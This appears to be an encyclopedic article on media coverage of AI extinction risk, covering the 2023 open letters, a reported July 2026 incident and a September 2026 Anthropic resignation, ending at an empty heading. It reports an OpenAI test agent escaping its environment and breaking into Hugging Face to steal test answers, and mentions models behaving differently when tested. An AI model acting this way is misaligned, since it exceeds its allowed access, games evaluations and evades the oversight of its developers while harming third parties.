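# How journalists, authors and commentators cover existential risk from AI

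## How extinction by AI became a news subject

Since 2023, newspapers, broadcasters, publishers and newsletter writers have regularly covered the claim that artificial intelligence could end human life, which used to circulate mostly among specialists. Those who make the claim argue that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend, a problem researchers call alignment. They say a superintelligence with other goals could escape its makers' control and kill everyone, perhaps only as a side effect of putting the world's resources to some other use. They do not assume that the machine would hate anyone or even be conscious, and they disagree considerably about how likely extinction is.

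An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity as a whole would survive, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off power to a continent for a month. Present harms are those AI causes now, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance, fraud and pollution. News stories often fail to distinguish between the three, and much of the dispute over how the news covers them is about which deserves attention.

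### Framing, agenda setting and standing

Scholars of journalism use the term "frame" for a story's choice of what to treat as the problem, its cause and its remedy. Two articles that Scientific American published on 22 July 2026 framed the same facts differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just disclosed that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether "rogue" was the right word.

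OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards loosened, when the agent broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The experts Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that it had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not of malicious goals. Others faulted the company for isolating and monitoring the test poorly. Cameron opens with the machine's misbehaviour, while Stokel-Walker focuses on OpenAI's failure to contain it, and their accounts suggest different remedies.

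Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Jones (2023), in *Don't Look Up!*, an issue of the Institute's own newsletter, reported "intense media coverage" by outlets including the New York Times, Fox, NBC and the Economist. Through agenda setting, any of those stories could lead a reader to rank AI among the country's serious problems for the first time, even if the reader thought the letter was foolish.

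People have standing in the news when reporters quote or describe them as someone whose view counts. In March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a prediction of human extinction, which he attributed to "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had been warning about AI for about twenty years, much of that time on blogs. Calling him a "blogger" would also have been accurate, but it would have given him far less standing.

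### Who writes about it

Writers who cover AI risk work under different arrangements, which affect what readers can expect of them. A beat reporter is paid a salary to write regularly about one field or industry. A desk editor assigns and checks the stories, often within hours, and the reporter has to keep going back to the same companies. An investigative reporter may spend months on a single story that someone doesn't want published, and editors and usually lawyers review the documents beforehand. Columnists are paid for their point of view, and their editors question facts but mostly leave the argument alone.

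Authors live on a publisher's advance and any royalties. Book editors work on structure and argument, but publishers seldom check facts, so authors hire a fact-checker or go without. Newsletter writers are paid by subscribers, sponsors or an employer with an interest in the subject, and many have no editor. Jones, for instance, reported on the success of a letter that his newsletter's publisher had written.

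The categories overlap in practice. Stokel-Walker is a freelancer who wrote under a magazine editor. Some of the most influential texts in this history were one-off magazine pieces by people who are not journalists.

### From celebrity warnings to the spring of 2023

For years, general readers heard about the risk of extinction from AI mainly when somebody famous raised it. In 2014, a few months after the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in his book *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. These remarks made headlines only briefly. Most AI news over the following years was about business and products, such as investments, driverless cars, voice assistants and a program that beat champions at the board game Go. Content studies show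 that the tone grew more critical, but the critical stories dealt largely with biased data, surveillance and disinformation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and readers could try the technology themselves. It released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Four events over the next eleven weeks made extinction a running news story.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came first. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would not ban AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter is dated 22 March but seems to have come out a week later, since Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, described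 it as published that day.

The letter does not use the word "extinction". It asks whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. These four questions range from present harms to existential risk, so a reporter could fairly write a story about either. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

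Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay published by TIME magazine on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and governments willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the halt. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note dated 31 March, now appended to copies of the essay. He said he meant that allies should be ready to bomb such a datacenter by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

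A day after the essay's publication, a reporter quoted its central sentence at a White House briefing. According to the official transcript for Thursday 30 March, he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the pause letter's signers wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way across government. The reporter then quoted the expert who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he went on. Jean-Pierre again cited the comprehensive process, complimented him on his delivery and, after one more exchange, thanked him "for the drama".

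Asher (2023), in the Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, identified the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Doocy did not mention Yudkowsky or TIME, but his question almost certainly came from the essay, because the quotation, the institute and the demand for an indefinite pause all match. The administration made no commitment in response. The exchange also shows how quickly a claim can change when it is repeated. Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI "could become self-aware", although Yudkowsky had written in the essay that none of the danger depends on machines being conscious. Online, the exchange became comedy, with "Robot Apocalypse" in the headline of Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*.

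Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at. His research on neural networks underlies most current AI, and he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In early May he left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. The New York Times broke the news, and Hinton promptly objected on Twitter to what he took to be its implication that he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could speak without having to consider the effect on the company. The same warning had come from an outsider in March, but news desks that would have hesitated to give Yudkowsky a headline readily gave one to a founder of the field.

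On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton and the chief executives of the leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

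Objections followed at once. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) suggested that executives liked the sentence for its lack of detail, since it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and commits them to nothing. The article also complained that the sentence turned attention away from demonstrable problems such as propaganda and bias. It was sceptical about extinction but did not rule it out, and its complaint does not depend on extinction being impossible.

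That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle them. Political correspondents now covered extinction as well as technology reporters did, because heads of government were discussing it on camera.

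### The summer of 2026

Campaigning continued after the summit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute hosted a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. For most of this period reporters were covering predictions, but in July 2026 they had an event to cover.

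OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on Tuesday 21 July, and headlines that day used the word "rogue", including Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Five days later, two Associated Press reporters framed the story around *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet sets off a nuclear war. Their article, which ABC7 New York ran as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), described the break-in as "a told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long warned of an existential threat. They also cautioned that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". In early August, The Week published *Rogue AI* (2026), with a headline that continued "Have we lost control?"

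The known damage was modest. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. The incident is relevant to one part of the extinction claim, whether developers can keep a capable system within the limits they set. The researchers had some right to say they had warned about this, but the incident is not evidence about whether such a system would kill anyone.

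Eight days after the disclosure, news organisations were reporting on another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), this time signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter said that these companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone "to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of the work.

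*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, opened with staff urging the government to slow AI development. That is stronger than what they signed, because a government could build every tool on their list without using any. CNN did have some basis for emphasizing a slowdown. The signers wanted the option "to buy time", Altman said in a podcast interview that week that the pace might have to change, and Anthropic told CNN it welcomed agreement on tools that include "the ability to slow it".

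*Pacing the Frontier*, like the pause letter of 2023, does not mention extinction in its joint text. Some signers went further in personal comments below it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it in order to survive. Reporters covering the letter therefore had to decide whether to treat it as a story about existential risk or about industrial policy, and could find signers to support either.

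Critics had been arguing about this coverage for more than three years by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off another round of stories. They make three main complaints. Some say the press takes extinction risk too lightly, treating it as a curiosity or a business story when prominent researchers describe it as a threat to everyone alive. Others say extinction stories help AI companies by advertising the power of their products and hiding the harm those products already do. A third group says coverage is tilted towards the fears of safety advocates by the advocates' money, much of it from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with the resources available.

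## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and how it was reported

All three groups of critics found support for their complaints in the coverage of Coxon's resignation. Coxon, a researcher, left one of the leading AI companies and wrote that the people building the technology believed it could kill everyone. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. A day later, a member of Congress was calling for a special session on AI.

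### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon, then 27, had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model acquires most of its general ability by learning to predict huge amounts of text. On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry.

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quoted most of his thread. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

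Coxon tried to explain why people who feared the technology went on building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but that they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. He still hoped that American companies would agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made this more likely. He warned that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

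Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* has the fullest quotations from both men. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called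 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about beliefs inside Anthropic, although all three men work on safety and may worry more than their colleagues do. They are much weaker evidence for his accusation of irresponsibility. Hubinger defended the company's efforts, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview, that he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ..."

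### From an exclusive to the evening news

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Early on Wednesday the technology site The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which already included Hubinger's reply and cautioned that his figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement. Axios wrote the same day that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that members of Congress needed to know about them.

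Nolan's article appeared at 10.35 that morning, New York time. At about two o'clock, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, another Axios exclusive, that Senator Bernie Sanders would brief senators of both parties on the dangers of AI. The Associated Press story was on the PBS website by half past five. That evening, the presenter of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) discussed the resignation with a reporter from the Wall Street Journal, which had been given the story first. Somebody also created a Wikipedia article about Coxon that day.

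In Mills's interview, published shortly after seven, Coxon said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he had left after four. He still owned equity in OpenAI, though. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics suspected that talk of extinction was a way of advertising them. Coxon is unlikely to have had that motive, since he gave up his Anthropic equity, but the companies still might have.

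By Thursday Coxon was giving many interviews, and reporters were asking what evidence he had. In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he offered no proof or specific examples. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing that was not already public. Axios had called him a "whistleblower" in the headline of Mills's interview.

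The criticism is fair on the charge of irresponsibility, since an insider could document a company's negligence. Forlini was less fair in writing that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. Coxon had mentioned agreements between companies and a possible temporary ban, though he gave no details of either.

Journalists then began to cover the coverage itself. On 19 September the public radio programme On the Media broadcast *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Five days later Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, alleged that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates among its clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the allegation to the Free Republic forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The allegation relies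 on unnamed sources, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it. If it is true, it helps to explain why he appeared on so many programmes, and readers should have known about it. It would not make his account of his colleagues' beliefs less accurate, because they had confirmed that account under their own names.

### Headlines and errors

Axios took its headline, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, almost word for word from Hubinger. The Associated Press used milder language than either Axios or Coxon. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that "some working on AI development" believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all".

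In Forlini's headline, Coxon claimed that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but Coxon's sentence was about what other people believed. Although he clearly shares the fear, the change affects what evidence readers should expect from him. Colleagues can confirm a report about their own beliefs, as three of them did within days, but nobody can confirm a forecast for 2030 that way.

HotHardware, a computer hardware site, published the least accurate report. Its headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026), contains two mistakes. Coxon worked on making models more capable, not on making them safe. The date seems to come from adding ten years to Hubinger's estimate, which Leong then attributed to Coxon. The first mistake matters because a warning from someone who built the systems is more surprising than one from someone who worked on their safety.

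CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* presented the danger as a future one. In his commentary *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the replies from Anthropic's staff as a threat, although Hubinger had been admitting to a risk.

The coverage also contained smaller errors. Nolan called Coxon an engineer and dated his thread to Monday. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but that figure was for views, and one person can account for several.

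The technology journalist Karl Bode made a more serious charge on 24 September. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of spending weeks misleading their audiences into thinking AI had reached "human-level awareness" and was about to wipe everyone out. He thinks the industry talked the press into the whole story.

The news reports of that week do not support this. Huamani, Nolan, Leong and The Next Web did not claim that any AI system was conscious or aware, and Axios stated that nobody was describing the threat as imminent. Coxon came closest to claiming consciousness. He told Mills that models "know when they're being tested", and in *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), a report by the Florida television station WPLG, he spoke of more capable systems with "the same independent volition". CBS News quoted him comparing AI development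 to *The Terminator*. A viewer could easily take such language to mean that the machines are conscious. Researchers who say that a model knows it is being tested usually mean that it writes this in its reasoning or behaves differently during the test, neither of which requires consciousness. The reporters can be faulted for repeating these phrases without explaining them, but that is a much smaller failing than the one Bode described.

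### Why this resignation spread

Huamani reported that Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views overnight. Mills reported more than 115 million views for Coxon's announcement by Wednesday evening, and Forlini reported more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon. For comparison, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

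Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article and that an editor had verified the information. Other news organisations' reporting supports the figure for Coxon, but the figures for Leike and Sharma appear to come only from Fortune. Even if those two figures were several times too low, Coxon's would still be far higher.

The three men's messages differed, however, and Coxon's was much easier to repeat than the other two. Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the words he quoted, Leike was complaining about a company's priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "from a whole series of interconnected crises", as Gizmodo reported in February, and cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism.

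Lichtenberg and Forlini both thought it mattered that current employees had backed him so quickly. Colleagues who still work at the company are harder to dismiss as disgruntled. But insiders had agreed in public before. The chief executives of three leading companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, and more than a thousand employees signed the July 2026 letter.

Coxon told Wired, according to Gizmodo, that people listened because AI systems had recently been escaping from their test environments. Leike and Sharma had no such events to point to. OpenAI's leaders had also been voicing alarm in the days before Coxon resigned, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a post that Sunday in favour of slowing down.

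Lichtenberg also pointed to public anger about data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, mainly after Sharma had left, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. People already angry with the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst of it. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the two things happened at about the same time. Many opponents of data centres are worried about their electricity bills, and nobody has shown that they were the people sharing Coxon's thread.

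These explanations do not easily account for the July letter, which produced a smaller political response even though it had far more insiders behind it, came eight days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and appeared when opinion had already turned against data centres. Its joint text did not mention extinction, and it had no single author whom a television producer could invite. The resignation probably drew a larger response partly because one named person made a plain statement.

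Chance may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. When someone voices a fear and others repeat it, people hear it more often, find it more plausible, and repeat it to still more people. This process can amplify an accurate warning as easily as a false one. A small accident at the start, such as which accounts shared a post first, can decide whether a cascade begins.

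If that is what happened, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to doubt him or to believe him over Sharma or Hinton. The theory is hard to test here because view counts measure how often X displayed a post, not whether people found it more convincing after seeing it repeatedly.

### What Congress did

*'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters story run by BNN Bloomberg, reported a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had received. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reported for Axios that by Friday 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026), the Democratic senator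 Chris Coons warned that the country was running towards a crisis.

Much of the legislation they discussed was older than the resignation:

- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon's thread, according to Hajdari, in *'A gamble with our lives'*. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new regulator had set safety rules.
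- Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been at it "for quite a while".
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had one requiring a "kill switch" that a person could operate.

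After the resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, and Lieu promoted his more loudly. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to congressional leaders cited the summer's hacks, which suggests that they used Coxon's resignation more as an opportunity to push the bill than as a reason for it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported a renewed push for the Frontier Act, a broader bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

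The newer proposals were mostly about process. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a bipartisan select committee, and two House members founded a caucus to begin work on a federal framework. Sanders invited Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, to his private briefing on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). News of the briefing came out less than a day after Coxon's thread, so Sanders may have been planning it already.

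Republican leaders were unmoved. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans thought the companies were after money. Press critics such as Bode share that suspicion. Some Democrats also had doubts. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

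In mid-September Solender described Congress as heading for that recess "with no tangible solution in sight", and no federal law on frontier AI had followed by December. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so any bill would need support from both parties. Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027 if they won control of either chamber. Representative Joe Morelle told Solender that it should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". Lieu had privately urged the party's House leaders to create a select committee like the one Gallego suggested, but on 11 September the minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided. Some members disliked the idea because the new panel might clash with existing committees.

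## The view that the press takes extinction risk too lightly

Nearly two years before Coxon's resignation, the journalist Shakeel Hashim accused his profession of repeating its mistake on climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and imminent. For decades afterwards, Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI*, reporters presented two sides instead of taking the scientific consensus seriously. He feared they were now doing the same with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most journalists, he wrote, met the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff".

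The comparison is limited, because AI researchers have reached no comparable consensus on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it would be. Hashim admitted that the people predicting AGI could be wrong, as others had been before. His requests to newsrooms were fairly modest. He wanted them to stop dismissing talk of AGI as a marketing stunt and to treat AGI as a possibility worth investigating, for instance by asking how police forces and armies would use it. He also wanted them to spend much more on AI coverage. He had a professional interest in that request, since he was grants director at Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. But he said in a podcast interview, *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), that AI reporters themselves complained of having far more stories than time.

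Critics who think the press takes extinction risk too lightly now object mainly to the questions journalists ask about it, rather than to a lack of coverage. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* still assumed that the public had moved on. By the autumn, Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* described readers as "flooded with articles" about the threat.

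### Allies with different worries

Writers who want more serious coverage differ in what they fear. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, made his case in a March 2025 column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He wrote that he used to scoff at AGI but now expected that a company would claim to have built it by 2026 or 2027. He thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be good or terrible for humanity. His advice was correspondingly mild, and he pointed out that most of it, such as stronger cybersecurity and better energy infrastructure, would be sensible anyway.

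His colleague Ezra Klein was more concerned with government. That same month Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, and said that "person after person" from the labs and government was telling him AGI was about to happen. Both columnists were asking readers to believe a forecast about capability, which a reader could accept and still think extinction very unlikely.

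Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, goes much further and regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In the podcast episode *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All* (2026), Piper, a staff writer at The Argument, discusses extinction and, separately, the risk that AI will make destructive bioweapons easier to build. The bioweapons risk doesn't depend on superintelligence, so even an editor who thinks extinction is fantasy has good reason to assign stories about it.

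Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has written a book about the industry, would object to the race even if it were safe. He describes the companies' goal as a "universal labor-replacing machine". He argues that building one anywhere would affect everyone irreversibly, so pursuing it without strong public support is "democratically illegitimate". In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, he calls the Hugging Face break-in a blaring warning but says that nobody needed it to know that the race should stop. Coverage based on his argument would discuss work and power as much as safety, and much of it would remain valid even if the extinction argument were wrong.

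### Why the belief is news

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares AI developers to a neighbour who tells you that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in your building. It argues that you should call the police even if you suspect him of lying. The writer is sceptical that AGI would kill everyone, but the argument does not depend on any forecast, which makes it more useful to an editor. If the people building AI are right about the danger, everyone needs to know. If they are wrong but sincere, some of the world's best-funded companies employ people who keep doing work they believe may help to end the human race. If they are lying about the danger, that is also newsworthy.

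Most of the evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) mocked the industry's message as "Our product will make you economically useless, and possibly kill you". His point was that few companies would choose that as an advertisement. Investors may hear it differently from customers, though. Roose recalled that when he covered the rise of social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos. Even the science writer Philip Ball, who dismisses the extinction claim as fantasy, thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

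The argument does lose force with repetition, and Ball is right that their claims were not new. Once readers know that people at Anthropic fear their own product, the next story needs another fact, such as what the company has done about the fear. Tom's neighbours would be justified in calling the police, but not in telling everyone that the building was about to blow up. Similarly, the insiders' belief gives reporters good reason to investigate the companies, but does not justify writing as though extinction were near.

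### Product launches and science fiction

Hashim told Filan that most AI coverage comes from technology publications and the technology sections of large newspapers. Filan suggested that many of those outlets serve enthusiasts who want to read about the newest phone or laptop. Journalists writing for those readers will naturally ask which model is best, who is ahead and who has raised money. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* invites readers to open three news sites after a major release and notice how alike the stories are. Such a story can be entirely accurate and still not address whether the company can control what it has built.

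Some campaigners have learned to work with this habit. At a large AI research conference in San Diego, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute briefed six journalists on an index that graded AI companies on safety. No company scored above a C+. Business reporters are used to covering rankings, so an index like this gives them a familiar way to write about safety, though the value of the grades depends on the quality of the criteria.

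One of the six described the briefing in *The View From Inside the AI Bubble*, which introduced the threat of superintelligence as "the stuff of science fiction". MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* compared waiting for AGI to waiting for the Second Coming. Filan had noticed the same attitude in newspapers, which will run a sympathetic profile of someone who fears AI, much as they might profile Christians who expect the end times, but never discuss the belief in their political pages. He doubted that any big column had asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would be better at preventing an AGI catastrophe, though one appeared a few days later, according to a note in the transcript. Hashim's explanation was that journalists find these ideas "kooky" and interesting but do not believe them.

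Sounding like fiction is not evidence against a claim. Novelists imagined submarines and trips to the moon before engineers built the machines, and they also imagined a great deal that never happened. But the resemblance may help explain why people find the claim persuasive. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks the industry has taken advantage of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. An editor worried about that should ask how, step by step, a particular system could do the harm, and have people outside the company check the answer.

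AI safety researchers share the blame with the press for the thin coverage. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a piece in Transformer, the newsletter Hashim edits, says that these researchers long preferred dense blog posts and closed-door meetings to the mainstream media, and saw little reason to explain AGI to people who were not drafting policy. This made it hard for reporters to engage with their arguments.

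### The sceptics' record

Hashim and Roose both argue that journalists keep underestimating what AI can do. Roose cited a set of very hard competition mathematics problems on which one OpenAI model scored 9% and another, released several months later, scored 74%. Two episodes from 2025 support their argument, one more clearly than the other.

In April of that year the technology critic Max Read answered Klein and Roose in CJR's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025). He doubted that people would look back on a period of wars, a new rivalry between great powers and the dismantling of the American state and decide that "all these chatbots" had been the biggest thing. Fifteen months later, according to Lovely, two OpenAI models found unknown flaws in two companies' software and combined them into an attack of more than 17,000 actions. "Chatbots" is no longer an adequate word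 for such systems. But Read was judging their importance over fifty or a hundred years, which nobody can check yet, and he had said that he did not want to downplay the technical advances.

The second case is clearer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. A blog post, *It’s No Surprise The Media Got AI So Wrong*, said that "GPT-5's flop" was vindicating long-time sceptics such as the podcaster Ed Zitron. By the following summer, Lovely could point to AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and to Mythos, an Anthropic model that he called a superhuman hacker. One disappointing launch had been very weak evidence about the trend. Zitron also doubts that the industry can make money, and technical progress does not prove that it can.

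Insiders seem to have erred in the other direction. Hashim reported in late 2024 that many people at AI companies expected that within two years computers could do everything humans can. Those two years are nearly up, and no system can do that yet. These are also only two cases, and neither side has counted every forecast. They do show that reporters should stop treating rapid progress as hype by default. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since a system could become extremely capable without escaping control or harming anyone.

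Read also raised an objection that improvements in AI do not resolve. He argued that "AGI" has no accepted, measurable definition, and that journalists who announce its arrival are adopting the industry's vocabulary when they should be keeping their distance. Reporters can address this by saying what a system did, on which task and with how much help. Lovely partly avoids the problem by describing the goal as replacing human labour, which economists can at least try to measure.

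### Whether insiders are good forecasters

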